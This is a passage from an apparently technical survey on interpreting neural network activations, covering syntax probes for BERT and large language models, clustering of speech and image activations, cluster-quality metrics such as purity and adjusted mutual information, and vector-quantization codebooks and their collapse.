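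The exact arrangement needs $n-1$ dimensions for $n$ words, so 64 dimensions are enough for any one sentence of up to 65 words. Hewitt and Manning found that accuracy stopped improving once $B$ had 64 or 128 output dimensions, although the activations had 768 or 1,024.

### How much of the tree comes back

Hewitt and Manning tested the probe on newspaper text with BERT and ELMo, an older recurrent language model. The score is the percentage of true links that appear in the predicted tree, ignoring the links' direction and type.

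| Method | Links recovered |
|---|---|
| Link each word to the next, without a model | 48.9% |
| ELMo's word vectors, before any context | 26.8% |
| The same vectors after an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

Linking neighbouring words in a chain already recovers almost half the links in the syntax tree, so that score is effectively the baseline. The untrained layer adds about 11 points, mostly through small departures from the chain, and BERT-large's training adds another 23.

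Hewitt and Manning took this as evidence that the activations embed entire trees. Accuracy is lower for complete trees, as it is for whole Othello boards. If errors were independent, a probe that gets 82.5% of links right would get all 19 links right in under 3% of 20-word sentences.

They also fitted a second matrix so that the squared length of $Bh_i$ approximates a word's depth, its distance from the root. In the ideal arrangement above, depth and squared length are equal. With layer 16 of BERT-large, the word with the smallest predicted depth was the true root in 90.1% of sentences. Depth also gives each link a direction, since the deeper word depends on the shallower one. *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020) describes an algorithm that combines the two probes into a directed tree.

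### Adding direction and type

"The cat chases the mouse" and "The mouse chases the cat" have the same distances between *cat*, *chases* and *mouse*. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, proposed that the missing information lies in angles. For two linked words, let $s=h_i-h_j$ be the difference between their activations. Their polar probe is a single matrix $B$, fitted to get the distances right and also to minimize the average of

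$$\bigl(\cos(Bs,Bs')-\mathbf 1[\text{same type}]\bigr)^2$$

over pairs of links $s$ and $s'$. The bracket $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if both links have the same type and 0 otherwise. Links of the same type should therefore be parallel and links of different types perpendicular. To classify a new link, the probe compares $Bs$ with the average direction for each type and picks the one with the largest cosine, ignoring its sign. The sign then shows which word is the head.

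These two aims can conflict. In "small grey mice", both adjectives depend on *mice* in the same way. If the two links had exactly the same direction and length, *small* and *grey* would be at the same point, and the spanning tree would wrongly link them to each other. The polar probe recovered about as many undirected links as the structural probe, so the compromise seems to reduce accuracy only slightly in practice.

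On held-out text, the polar probe made two links of the same type more nearly parallel than two links of different types 95% of the time. The figure was 74% for the structural probe, 80% for raw activations with no probe, and 50%, or chance, for a polar probe on an untrained network. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that raw activations score this high because nouns lie near other nouns and verbs near other verbs, so the difference between a noun and a verb points roughly the same way each time. Part of what looks like a code for grammatical relations may therefore be a code for word classes.

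The polar probe scored 70.2% on BERT-large, 62.9% on Llama-2-7B and 60.6% on Mistral-7B when a link counted as correct only if its type and direction were also right. BERT-large is about a twentieth the size of the other two models, but unlike theirs, its activations for each word draw on the words both before and after it.

### Nearby words, deep clauses and distracting nouns

Most links in ordinary text are short, so an average over it can hide systematic failures. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) fitted both probes to layer 16 of the same three models, then examined which links the probes missed. They tested on held-out web text and on 80,000 generated sentences in which they could vary one property at a time. As a baseline, they built spanning trees from the distances between raw activations, without $B$.

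The probes were biased towards nearby words. In sentences such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", putting three words between subject and verb lowered accuracy on that link by about 40 percentage points. Neither adverb could be the subject, so the separation alone was enough to cause the errors. The polar probe's accuracy fell more slowly.

The probes were also less accurate on deeper links. In web text, they did no better than raw activations on links whose head was ten steps below the root. The generated sentences included nested ones such as "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", in which the innermost subject and verb, *fox protects*, are always adjacent. Accuracy on this pair fell as the number of nested clauses grew, and the probes again did no better than raw activations. Over all links, however, the probes were far more accurate than raw activations.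 Within a nested sentence, inner pairs were easier to recover than outer ones despite being deeper, because they were closer together, so distance in the sentence apparently matters more than depth.

Nouns between subject and verb caused the most obvious mistakes. With a single intervening phrase, as in "The keys to the cabinet are big", the polar probe tended to link the verb to both nouns, and wrong trees outnumbered correct ones. Errors were more common when both nouns were singular or both plural, and when the verb had the wrong form. People make similar agreement mistakes, but they have no trouble with a sentence this simple. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* had reported better results, with four examples in which BERT-large kept subject and verb close despite added nouns. In the 2025 tests, the problem was somewhat milder in BERT-large than in the left-to-right models, which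 may explain part of the difference. The small number of examples in the earlier paper may explain the rest.

The team measured word predictability as surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives a word in its context. In web text, surprisal had little or no effect on accuracy. In the generated sentences, accuracy rose slightly with the surprisal of the head and fell slightly with that of the dependent word.

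These failures may come from the probe rather than the model. Most links in the training text join adjacent words, so a matrix fitted to them may favour neighbours even if the model represents distant links well. Diego-Simón and colleagues list this as a possible cause, along with nonlinear encoding and errors by the models themselves. Fitting the probe on sentences with many long links would help tell these causes apart.

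### Which links are easy

Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, scored each of 42 link types separately. Across five models, the structural probe recovered between 76% and 82% of all links in newspaper text, and BERT-base scored higher than GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights. Scores varied widely by link type. They were near their highest for fixed expressions such as "up to" and lowest for adverbial clauses, as in "the cookies burned because I forgot them", where the link runs from *burned* to *forgot*. The training text contained 6,210 links to adverbial clauses and only 1,393 inside fixed expressions, so a lack of examples isn't the reason.

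Two properties account for most of the differences between link types. In BERT-base, doubling a type's typical distance in the sentence lowered recovery by about 17 percentage points. The other property is how varied the heads are, measured by an entropy that counts similar words as partly the same. Each extra bit of entropy lowered recovery by about 8 points. Together with the spread of distances, these two properties explained 74% of the variation between types.

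The effect of varied heads is harder to reconcile with abstract grammar. The object relation is the same whether the verb is *eat* or *postpone*, so if the activations encoded it separately from the words, varying the verbs should make little difference. Vigneaux and colleagues interpret the effect as a limit on abstraction in the models, though a single linear map may also have trouble fitting many different words at once.

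They also probed a version of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, trained on text with its words in random order. The probe recovered at most 9.3% of links. This is suspiciously low, since a random tree on 20 words gets about 10% of the links right, and Hewitt and Manning got 26.8% from word vectors without any information about order. The loss of word order alone may not explain the low score, so the result may be only weak evidence that the structure comes from ordinary training on ordered text.

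### Sentences without meaning

In ordinary text, meaning is a useful clue to syntax. Anyone who sees *dog*, *mailman* and *barked* can guess the subject of *barked* without any grammar. A probe that relies on meaning might therefore fail on a sentence like Chomsky's "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but makes no sense, while a probe that reads grammar should still work.

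In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) fitted two probes on normal sentences. They tested them on sentences with the same trees, but with many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs replaced by invented words that had the right endings. One was the structural probe. The other was a "perceptron probe", which has the same kind of matrix but learns to get the final tree right instead of the distances.

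The share of links recovered by the perceptron probe fell by an average of 15.4 points across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. For the structural probe, the measure was the rank correlation between predicted and true distances. One baseline uses the same typical tree for every sentence of a given length, and BERT's lead over it shrank from 0.078 to 0.037. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly worse than the 0.584 from linking each word to the next.

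Hall Maudslay and Cotterell concluded that existing probes use meaning and so cannot support claims about grammar. They show convincingly that the probes use meaning, but their conclusion about grammar goes too far. On the nonsense sentences, BERT with the perceptron probe still scored 20.4 points higher than word vectors that contained each word's position but no context, and neither meaning nor position easily explains that lead. They also caution that the drop in scores on nonsense sentences may reflect weak probes instead of weak models, and that a fair test would also train the probes on nonsense, for which they had too few invented words. A model probably also splits an invented word into fragments that rarely appeared together in its training data, which could distort the activations for reasons unrelated to grammar.

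The surprisal results from 2025 seem to support the probes, and Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that nonsense should impair the probes less than long or deep links do. But a surprising real word still has a meaning and a familiar word class, so those results don't replace a test with invented words.

Another weakness is that undirected trees are easy to guess. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell count only 125 possible trees for five words, some far more common than others. They count just over a billion when each link also has a direction and one of 36 types. High scores for these complete trees would be much harder to get from word order. *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (2023) combines nonsense sentences with a probe that predicts complete trees. The probe starts from the most probable root and repeatedly attaches the nearest remaining word.

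### A rival theory of syntax

The structural probe is trained on dependency trees, so it might find them even in a model that organizes grammar differently. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (Chen and Chin, 2026) tested whether the probe's distances also reflect distinctions that the trees leave out. Its probes for 13 left-to-right models, with 1 to 27 billion weights, recovered 56 to 67% of undirected links in web text. GPT-2, also a left-to-right model, reached 78% on newspaper text, so the lower scores probably have more to do with the text and the annotation scheme than with reading direction.

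The rival is phase theory, from Chomsky's Minimalist Program, in which the grammar completes a sentence in chunks called phases. Chen and Chin compared questions like these:

- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
- What did she think he ate?

The embedded subject (*him* or *he*) and its verb are one link apart in all three dependency trees. If the probe's distances reflected only those trees, the three distances between subject and verb should be equal. But in all 13 models, at a majority of layers, the distance was longer in the second question than in the first, and shorter in the third than in the first. The extra word *to* could explain the longer distance but not the shorter one, because the subject and verb are adjacent in both *him eat* and *he ate*.

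Chen and Chin propose that two words are closer when they share a completed phase. In the third question, a phase boundary separates the subject and verb, but a larger phase contains both, and its effect of bringing them closer together is stronger than the boundary's effect. Phase theory doesn't cover distances between activations, and it doesn't determine which of the two effects should be stronger.

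A control experiment weakens the result further. It used *expect* as the main verb in both "What did she expect him to eat?" and "What did she expect he ate?" The second question still gave the shorter distance in all 13 models, but the word *to* in the first might explain that difference. The second question's distance was no longer reliably shorter than the *see* question's, and in four models the median difference was positive.

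Chen and Chin got better evidence by replacing the activation at the main verb with one from another sentence, for example using the activation for *think* in place of the one for *expect*, without changing the text. This swap should bring the embedded subject and verb closer together and move *what* further from the subject, and the reverse swap should do the opposite. All four shifts went the predicted way in 8 of the 13 models. Swapping in a verb that takes the same kind of clause had smaller and inconsistent effects. So in most of these models, the type of clause that a verb introduces affects distances among later words in a way that dependency trees don't record. Chen and Chin leave open whether it also affects the models' output.

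## Clustering activations without labels

All the probes so far start from labels that a researcher chose in advance, such as the contents of a square or the links in a syntax tree. Clustering uses only the activations. An algorithm sorts them into groups of nearby vectors, and researchers then check whether the groups match familiar categories, such as speech sounds, objects or kinds of word. This can reveal categories that nobody thought to label, but the algorithm can also produce groups when the data has no real ones.

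### How k-means works

The most common algorithm, k-means, divides activations into $k$ groups, each with a centre. The researcher chooses $k$, and the algorithm does the rest:

1. Pick $k$ starting centres, for example $k$ of the activations.
2. Assign each activation to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average of its activations.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no activation changes group.

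Neither step 2 nor step 3 can increase the total squared distance

$$\sum_i \lVert h_i-\mu_{c(i)}\rVert^2,$$

where $\mu_{c(i)}$ is the centre of the group that contains activation $h_i$. The algorithm therefore always stops, though sometimes at a poor solution. Researchers usually run it from several starting points and keep the result with the smallest total.

Suppose the numbers are 0, 1, 2, 9, 10 and 11, and the centres start at 0 and 1. In the first round, only 0 is assigned to the first centre, and the second centre moves to 6.6, the average of the other five numbers. Now 1 and 2 are closer to the first centre, so they switch to it. The centres move to 1 and 10, and nothing changes after that.

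Given the numbers 1 to 6 and starting centres at 1 and 6, the algorithm returns {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, although the gap between 3 and 4 is no wider than any other. It would also return two groups for a perfectly smooth cloud of points. A steep fall in the total squared distance doesn't show that the groups are real, because it happens with smooth data too. For points spread evenly along a line, $k$ groups leave $1/k^2$ of the total, so two groups reduce it by 75%.

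### Choosing the number of groups

One common method is to plot the total against $k$ and look for an "elbow", a bend after which extra groups change the total little. Another is the silhouette score. For each point, let $a$ be the average distance to the other members of its group and $b$ the average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, which is close to 1 for a point in a compact, well-separated group and close to 0 for a point on a border.

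Both methods work best when the data has clear gaps. *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (Dalvi, Khan and colleagues, 2022) found neither reliable for word activations. It settled on 1,000 clusters, which avoided many clusters with over 1,000 tokens or with fewer than five different words. This is a sensible way to get clusters that people can inspect, but the number 1,000 is not a finding about BERT.

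Repeating the clustering provides only a limited check. In *HuBERT*, Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021) clustered a speech model's activations ten times for each setting and scored how well the clusters matched speech sounds. The scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, had a standard deviation of at most 0.012. But the borders between clusters can still differ between two runs with almost the same score.

### Why purity rises with the number of groups

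If labels are available, researchers can measure how well the clusters match them. The simplest measure, purity, gives each cluster its most common label and counts how many items that gets right:

$$\text{purity}=\sum_c p(c)\max_y p(y\mid c).$$

Splitting a cluster never lowers its purity, because both parts can keep the old label. Suppose someone labels 1,000 items A or B by flipping a coin, then sorts them at random into groups of equal size. The groups have nothing to do with the labels, but the average scores are:

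| Groups | Purity | $I(C;Y)/H(Y)$ | NMI | AMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54% | 1% | under 1% | 0% |
| 100 | 62% | 8% | 2% | 0% |
| 500 | 75% | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 18% | 0% |

The third column is the share of the uncertainty about the label $Y$ that the cluster $C$ removes. For speech sounds, it is known as phone-normalized mutual information, or PNMI. Normalized mutual information (NMI) divides by the average of both entropies instead:

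$$\mathrm{NMI}=\frac{2I(C;Y)}{H(C)+H(Y)}.$$

This penalizes large numbers of clusters, but not enough to cancel out chance. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) subtracts $E$, the average mutual information of random groupings with the same group sizes:

$$\mathrm{AMI}=\frac{I(C;Y)-E}{\tfrac12\bigl(H(C)+H(Y)\bigr)-E}.$$

It is 1 for a perfect match and averages 0 for random groups.

Chance matters less when each cluster has thousands of members. Purity still tends to rise with $k$, because smaller regions mix fewer labels, even when the points form a smooth cloud. Hsu and colleagues therefore warn against comparing the purity of clusterings with different numbers of units. They also report cluster purity, the share of each sound's occurrences that are in its most common cluster. Cluster purity usually falls as $k$ rises.

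### Speech units and phonemes

A phoneme is a class of sounds that speakers of a language treat as the same, such as the first sound in "pat". HuBERT computes one activation for every 20 milliseconds of speech. Researchers often run k-means on these activations and use the resulting codes as speech units.

The network learned without transcripts, but not without clusters. Hsu and colleagues first ran k-means on a standard set of 39 numbers that describe the spectrum of each short stretch of sound. They trained a network to predict the clusters of hidden stretches from the surrounding speech. Then they clustered that network's activations at layer 6 and trained a new network to predict the new clusters. The PNMI between clusters and phonemes was:

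| What they clustered | 100 clusters | 500 clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral features | 0.253 | 0.287 |
| Activations of the first network | 0.575 | 0.686 |

At 500 clusters, replacing the spectral features with activations raises the match with phonemes by 0.40, while going from 100 to 500 clusters of activations raises it by only 0.11. The match is therefore mostly due to the network rather than the number of clusters. The network's training targets matched phonemes much less well than the clusters of its activations, so the network didn't simply copy the phonemes from its targets.

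Still, a network trained to predict clusters may form clearer clusters than one trained another way. In *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*, Huo and Dunbar (2025) examined which part of HuBERT's training matters. Changing the loss function made little difference. In the second network, trained to predict clusters of the first network's activations, the final layers correlated more strongly with phonemes and words and less strongly with the speaker's identity. Training wav2vec 2.0, a similar speech model, for as long as both networks together did not have this effect. The study measured correlations, not gaps between clusters, but it shows that re-clustering shapes what HuBERT's activations contain. Wav2vec 2.0 also learns a codebook during training, so it is not a cluster-free comparison.

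*DiscoPhon* (Poli, Khentout et al., 2026) tested speech units on languages absent from the models' original training data. In six test languages, 256 k-means units from versions of HuBERT had a PNMI of 49 to 58%. The researchers then translated each unit into its most frequent phoneme and compared the result with the correct transcript. The error rates were 98 to 127%. They can exceed 100% because extra phonemes count as errors. The units often change in the middle of a phoneme, and each change can add an extra phoneme to the predicted transcript.

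The same models did far better on ABX, a test of the activations themselves. It checks whether the activations for two recordings of the same short sequence, such as /beg/, are closer to each other than to those for a sequence that differs in one sound, such as /bag/. The error rate was 5 to 9%. ABX is easier than transcription because it compares one pair of sounds at a time, with the same sounds around them. But the difference in results is consistent with activations that distinguish phonemes without forming one group for each.

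A stricter version of the test allowed only one cluster per phoneme and one for silence. Error rates rose to between 120 and 265%, even though the models now included SpidR, which had outperformed HuBERT with 256 units. Poli and colleagues attribute this to the one-to-one matching. Silence and common vowels naturally take up several clusters, so some units have to represent phonemes they fit badly.

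Some of the errors come from clustering each 20-millisecond stretch separately. *A Simple HMM with Self-Supervised Representations for Phone Segmentation* (2024) keeps the k-means centres but adds a constraint that divides the codes into segments over time. Both purity measures improved in every configuration.

Using more clusters also helps, but not by bringing the units closer to one per phoneme. Kothari, Gangwar and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Multi-Speaker Unit Vocoders*, clustered the activations of a model for Indian languages and trained a second network to turn the units back into speech. For Bengali:

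| | 500 clusters | 10,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Phoneme purity | 0.336 | 0.539 |
| PNMI | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| Cluster purity | 0.123 | 0.049 |
| Word errors in the regenerated speech | 60.4% | 25.1% |

The drop in word errors is evidence that the extra clusters carry real information, which the rise in purity alone could not show. But each phoneme is spread over more clusters. The most common cluster for the vowel /i/ was the same in Bengali, Hindi, Tamil and Telugu when there were 500 clusters, but different in each language when there were 10,000.

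Plots can make clusters seem to match phonemes better than they do. In *An Empirical Analysis of Discrete Unit Representations in Speech Language Modeling Pre-training*, Labrak et al. (2025) plot phonemes against 250 units and take the clear diagonal as evidence that the units specialize. K-means numbers its clusters arbitrarily, so a diagonal appears only after someone sorts the units by phoneme. Sorting random numbers the same way would also produce a diagonal, though a fainter one.

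### When the measures disagree

*Discrete representations in neural models of spoken language* (Higy, Gelderloos and colleagues, 2021) compared four measures on the same codes. It used two networks, one trained to reconstruct audio and the other to match spoken captions with pictures. Both had codebooks built in during training, so the codes did not come from clustering frozen activations, but the measures are the same.

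Two of the measures, NMI and the accuracy of a linear probe that predicts phonemes from codes, gave similar results. The third measure was ABX, and the fourth was representational similarity analysis, which computes the distance between every pair of utterances twice, once using their codes and once using their phonemes, and correlates the two sets of distances.

For the picture-matching network, ABX and the similarity analysis correlated at only 0.16 across versions of the network. When the researchers ran the similarity analysis on three-phoneme snippets like those in ABX, the correlation rose to 0.93, so the length of the recordings explained most of the disagreement. For the audio network, the correlation was above 0.9 either way.

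Short snippets put large codebooks at a disadvantage. The distance between two snippets is the number of edits needed to turn one sequence of codes into the other, relative to the length of the longer sequence. With a codebook of 1,024 codes and only a few codes per snippet, two recordings of /beg/ may have no codes in common, which makes them as far apart as /beg/ and /bag/. The picture-matching network generally scored best with 512 or 1,024 codes on whole utterances, but with fewer on ABX. Researchers who each used only one of these tests could therefore reach opposite conclusions about codebook size.

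The best NMI was slightly above 0.25, and Higy and colleagues call the match with phonemes "moderate at best". This figure is not comparable to HuBERT's PNMI. If the entropy were 5 bits for phonemes and 10 bits for codes, an NMI of 0.25 would correspond to a PNMI of 0.375, and the NMI of even perfect codes could not exceed 0.67.

### What the codes leave out

Replacing an activation with its cluster number discards all differences within the cluster. K-means tends to preserve the differences that put activations far apart, whether or not they matter to a listener.

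In Mandarin, "ma" can mean "mother" or "horse" depending on its tone, which is a pattern of pitch. Osakuade and King (2024), in *Do Discrete Self-Supervised Representations of Speech Capture Tone Distinctions?*, trained classifiers to identify vowels and tones, first from HuBERT's activations and then from 200 k-means codes. The table shows F1 scores, where 1 is perfect:

| | Activations | Codes |
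|---|---|---|
| Mandarin vowels | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Mandarin tones | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Yoruba vowels | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| Yoruba tones | 0.86 | 0.49 |

The cluster codes seem to lose a lot of information about both tones and vowels. Osakuade and King conclude that clustering removes tone in particular, which fits the Mandarin results, but in Yoruba clustering harmed vowels slightly more than tones. Neither using 1,000 clusters nor using models trained on the languages being tested made much difference.

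English uses pitch for intonation, for example to distinguish a question from a statement. *Probing neural audio codecs for distinctions among English nuclear tunes* (Vigneaux and Cole, 2026) looks for eight intonation melodies in Mimi, a network that compresses speech into codes for voice assistants. Mimi was trained with its codebooks in place, so its activations could adapt to the codes, unlike HuBERT's activations when clustered with k-means. The best linear probes identified the melody 31% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Speakers reliably distinguish only five classes among these melodies, and accuracy for those five was 45%. For simple contrasts such as rising against falling pitch, accuracy was 74 to 89%.

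Probes on the activations before quantization always did at least as well as probes on any one codebook. But they also did poorly on the finer distinctions, so quantization cannot be the main reason for the low scores. Mimi's first codebook, which its designers trained to carry meaning, held less information about the melodies than its second, which helps reconstruct the sound. Ballier, Saloev and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Is Prosody Encoded in the Neural Audio Codec Mimi?* that the first codebook tracks individual speech sounds, while pitch and duration correlate moderately with the others.

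### Predicting image clusters from concepts

A photograph may show a dog, a beach and a striped towel, and a cluster may correspond to any combination of them. To handle this, Laina and colleagues reversed the usual direction of a probe. Their method, quantized reverse probing, clusters the activations of a frozen image network and then trains a linear classifier to predict each image's cluster from a list of the concepts in the image.

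As with an ordinary probe, the classifier's cross-entropy gives a lower bound on mutual information, here between clusters and concepts. Write $C$ for the cluster, $Y$ for the list of concepts and $q(C\mid Y)$ for the classifier's predicted probability. The average surprise of the classifier exceeds the true conditional entropy by

$$\mathbb E[-\log q(C\mid Y)]-H(C\mid Y)=\mathbb E\left[\log\frac{p(C\mid Y)}{q(C\mid Y)}\right]\ge 0.$$

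The right-hand side is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. Since $I(C;Y)=H(C)-H(C\mid Y)$, it follows that

$$I(C;Y)\ge H(C)-\mathbb E[-\log q(C\mid Y)].$$

The entropy of the clusters is calculated from the number of images in each, and the cross-entropy is measured on images that the classifier has not trained on.

The advantage over ordinary probes shows in the paper's example of red and blue shapes, on which a linear probe for colour scores only 50%. One such layout is:

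| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | red squares | blue squares |
| **Bottom** | blue circles | red circles |

A line that cuts off one corner would get the colour of 75% of the points right. But minimizing cross-entropy sets the weights to zero because the layout is symmetric, so the probe's accuracy is 50%.

A linear reverse probe does not have this difficulty. If it gives each cluster 6 points for the right colour and 6 for the right shape, then for a red square the correct cluster scores 12, the two that match in one respect score 6 each, and the one that matches in neither scores 0. After the softmax, the correct cluster has a probability of 99.5%, and the cross-entropy is about 0.007 bits. Four equally large clusters have an entropy of 2 bits, so the bound is 1.993 bits, almost the maximum.

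The reverse probe can also miss information. Suppose one cluster contained red squares and blue circles, and the other contained red circles and blue squares. Colour and shape together would determine the cluster exactly, which is 1 bit of information, but a linear classifier would do no better than chance and the bound would be zero. A low score can therefore mean that the clusters follow a rule too complicated for the classifier.

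Laina and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They made 1,000 clusters for each network and described the images with ImageNet's own categories plus objects, scenes, materials and textures that other networks had detected. These were some of the results in 2022 for networks of the same design, ResNet-50:

| Training | Linear probe accuracy | NMI | AMI |
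|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v1, without labels | 60.6% | 55.9% | 44.4% |
| DINO, without labels | 75.3% | 68.7% | 61.2% |
| MoCo-v3, without labels | 74.6% | 71.5% | 64.5% |
| With ImageNet's labels | – | 83.2% | 78.8% |

DINO scored slightly higher than MoCo-v3 on the standard test, a linear probe for ImageNet categories, but MoCo-v3's clusters were easier to predict from concepts. Networks whose training involved clustering also tended to rank higher than others with similar linear accuracy. As with HuBERT, the training method probably affects how well the activations cluster. The high score in the last row is less surprising because that network's training labels were among the concepts and there were as many clusters as categories.

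The extra concepts mattered most where ImageNet's categories were too coarse. In one network, two clusters both contained French horns, and the classifier could tell them apart only when it had information about which images included a person. Such details show how two clusters differ, but not that there is a gap between them, because k-means would also split a continuous range of images from horns alone to horns with players.

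### Word clusters in BERT

Dalvi and colleagues clustered words in context, using about 210,000 word occurrences from news text. They left out function words and words that occurred only once or more than ten times. They used hierarchical clustering, which starts with every occurrence in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the total squared distance within clusters. They cut the resulting tree at 1,000 clusters.

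Three annotators examined 279 clusters from BERT's last layer, along with the sentences their words came from, and judged 243 (87%) meaningful. Some clusters were finer than standard grammatical categories. For example, decimal numbers formed one cluster for percentages and a neighbouring one for amounts of money. Another cluster combined *mothers* and *aunt* with *housekeeper* and *maid*, even where the sentence did not mention anyone's gender.

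The 87% is hard to interpret without a baseline. A cluster counted as meaningful if its words shared any recognizable property, including a prefix or a position in the sentence, and annotators could probably find such a property in many clusters of word vectors that ignore context. Matching the clusters to existing categories is a stricter test. In 30% of the clusters, at least 90% of the words had the same part of speech, and with coarser parts of speech this rose to 50% of the clusters. Only 10% of the clusters matched a tag from a standard semantic set that well.

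When Dalvi and colleagues assigned new words to the cluster with the nearest centre, many went to the wrong cluster, which they attributed to the clusters' irregular shapes. A linear classifier trained to recognize the clusters did better, with a precision of 75%. K-means would have divided the same data differently because it assigns each point to the nearest centre.

*Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) uses the same kind of hierarchical clustering to explain a model's individual predictions. The main obstacle is memory, since the algorithm compares every pair of vectors. In tests by Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, it needed 229 gigabytes for 200,000 tokens and failed on larger sets. K-means handled 500,000 tokens in about seven minutes with 17.5 gigabytes. (The paper's own proposal is a codebook learned together with a small encoder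 and decoder.)

Yu and colleagues also tested whether the clusters are related to a model's output. They removed the direction of a cluster's average vector from an activation in the last layer and measured how much the model's confidence in its answer changed. For Llama-2-7B, removing directions found by hierarchical clustering had 1.6 to 2.6 times the effect of removing those found by k-means. For RoBERTa and Qwen2.5-3B, the two methods were about equal. So k-means, which needs less compute, may be good enough for some models, but for Llama-2 it seems to miss directions that matter more to the output.

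## Learned codebooks on stored activations

K-means clusters the activations as the model produced them. Vector quantization can do the same, but it can also learn to transform the activations so that they fit a small set of codes better. Engineers have long used it to compress signals, and it spread through machine learning with the VQ-VAE, a 2017 network that turns an image into a grid of codes. Vector quantization can probe stored activations without labels, but if it learns to transform them, it can also create groups that were not in the original activations.

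### How vector quantization works

For an activation $h$, the probe first computes

$$z=\mathrm{norm}(Wh+b).$$

The matrix $W$ projects the activation, often to fewer dimensions, and the normalization gives all vectors a similar scale, so that a few long ones don't dominate the distances. The probe then finds the nearest of its $K$ codebook entries,

$$k=\arg\min_j\lVert z-e_j\rVert^2,$$

and replaces $z$ with $e_k$. In most versions, a decoder $D$ then tries to reconstruct $h$ from $e_k$ alone. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *NSVQ*, study why this kind of training fails with large codebooks. For one vector, the standard loss they start from is

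$$\lVert h-D(e_k)\rVert^2+\lVert \mathrm{sg}[z]-e_k\rVert^2+\beta\lVert z-\mathrm{sg}[e_k]\rVert^2.$$

The symbol sg, for "stop-gradient", means that training treats whatever is in the brackets as a constant. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second term pulls the code towards the vector. The last term, the commitment loss, pulls the vector towards the code and is weighted by $\beta$, usually between 0.1 and 0.25.

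Training adjusts weights by following derivatives, and the assignment step doesn't have a useful one. A small change in $z$ normally leaves the nearest code the same, so the derivative is zero and the projection would learn nothing from the reconstruction error. The usual trick, the straight-through estimator, is to give the decoder

$$\tilde z=z+\mathrm{sg}[e_k-z].$$

This equals $e_k$, but its derivative with respect to $z$ is that of $z$ itself. If the decoder would have done better with a slightly smaller input, training makes $z$ slightly smaller, as though $z$ had not been quantized. The approximation is reasonable when $z$ is close to its code.

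Many versions drop the middle term of the loss and update the codebook with a moving average instead. Yu and colleagues keep a running count $n_j$ and a running sum $m_j$ for each code:

$$n_j\leftarrow\lambda n_j+(1-\lambda)N_j,\qquad m_j\leftarrow\lambda m_j+(1-\lambda)\sum_{i:\,k_i=j}z_i,\qquad e_j\leftarrow\frac{m_j}{n_j},$$

where $N_j$ is the number of vectors in the current batch that chose code $j$, and $\lambda$ is 0.99. Suppose a code is at 5, with a count of 10 and a sum of 50, and ten vectors with an average of 6 choose it. The count stays at 10, the sum becomes 50.1 and the code moves to 5.01.

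A code with no assigned vectors stays where it is, because its count and sum shrink by the same factor, and it may never be used again. Yu and colleagues therefore make a code eligible for a reset after 100 training steps without an assignment. A reset moves the code to one of the vectors in the current batch that are farthest from their own codes.

### Counting the codes in use

The perplexity of a codebook is $2^H$, where $H$ is the entropy, in bits, of the codes that the vectors receive. It is the number of equally common codes that would have the same entropy. For a codebook with four entries:

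| Shares of the four codes | Codes used at least once | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 4 | 4.0 |
| 50%, 25%, 12.5%, 12.5% | 4 | 3.4 |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 4 | 1.2 |

The last row is an example of codebook collapse, in which nearly all vectors get one or a few codes. Utilization, the share of codes used at least once, would be 100% in all three rows and would miss it. (Liu's probe of V-JEPA 2 has a codebook of eight, so its perplexity cannot exceed 8.)

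Larger codebooks usually leave more of their capacity idle. Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, trained codebooks of different sizes on RoBERTa's activations for movie reviews. Perplexity was 30 with 50 codes, 139 with 400 and 185 with 1,200. (Elsewhere the paper gives about 210 for what look like the same settings with 400 codes, so the trend is more reliable than the exact values.)

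### Why codes die

Lu and colleagues trace collapse to the encoder, which here means everything between the input and the codebook. Suppose vector A is nearest to code 1 and vector B to code 2. A training step on A moves code 1 and changes the encoder's weights, which shifts B but not code 2. If B ends up closer to code 1 than to code 2, code 2 has no vector left.

The loss of codes can then reinforce itself. The surviving codes have to represent vectors farther away, so the gap $\epsilon=e_k-z$ grows and the straight-through estimator becomes less accurate. To a first approximation, its error in the encoder's gradient is $J^\top H_\ell\,\epsilon$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the encoder's output with respect to its weights and $H_\ell$ is the curvature of the decoder's loss. The less accurate gradients disturb the encoder further, and more codes go unused.

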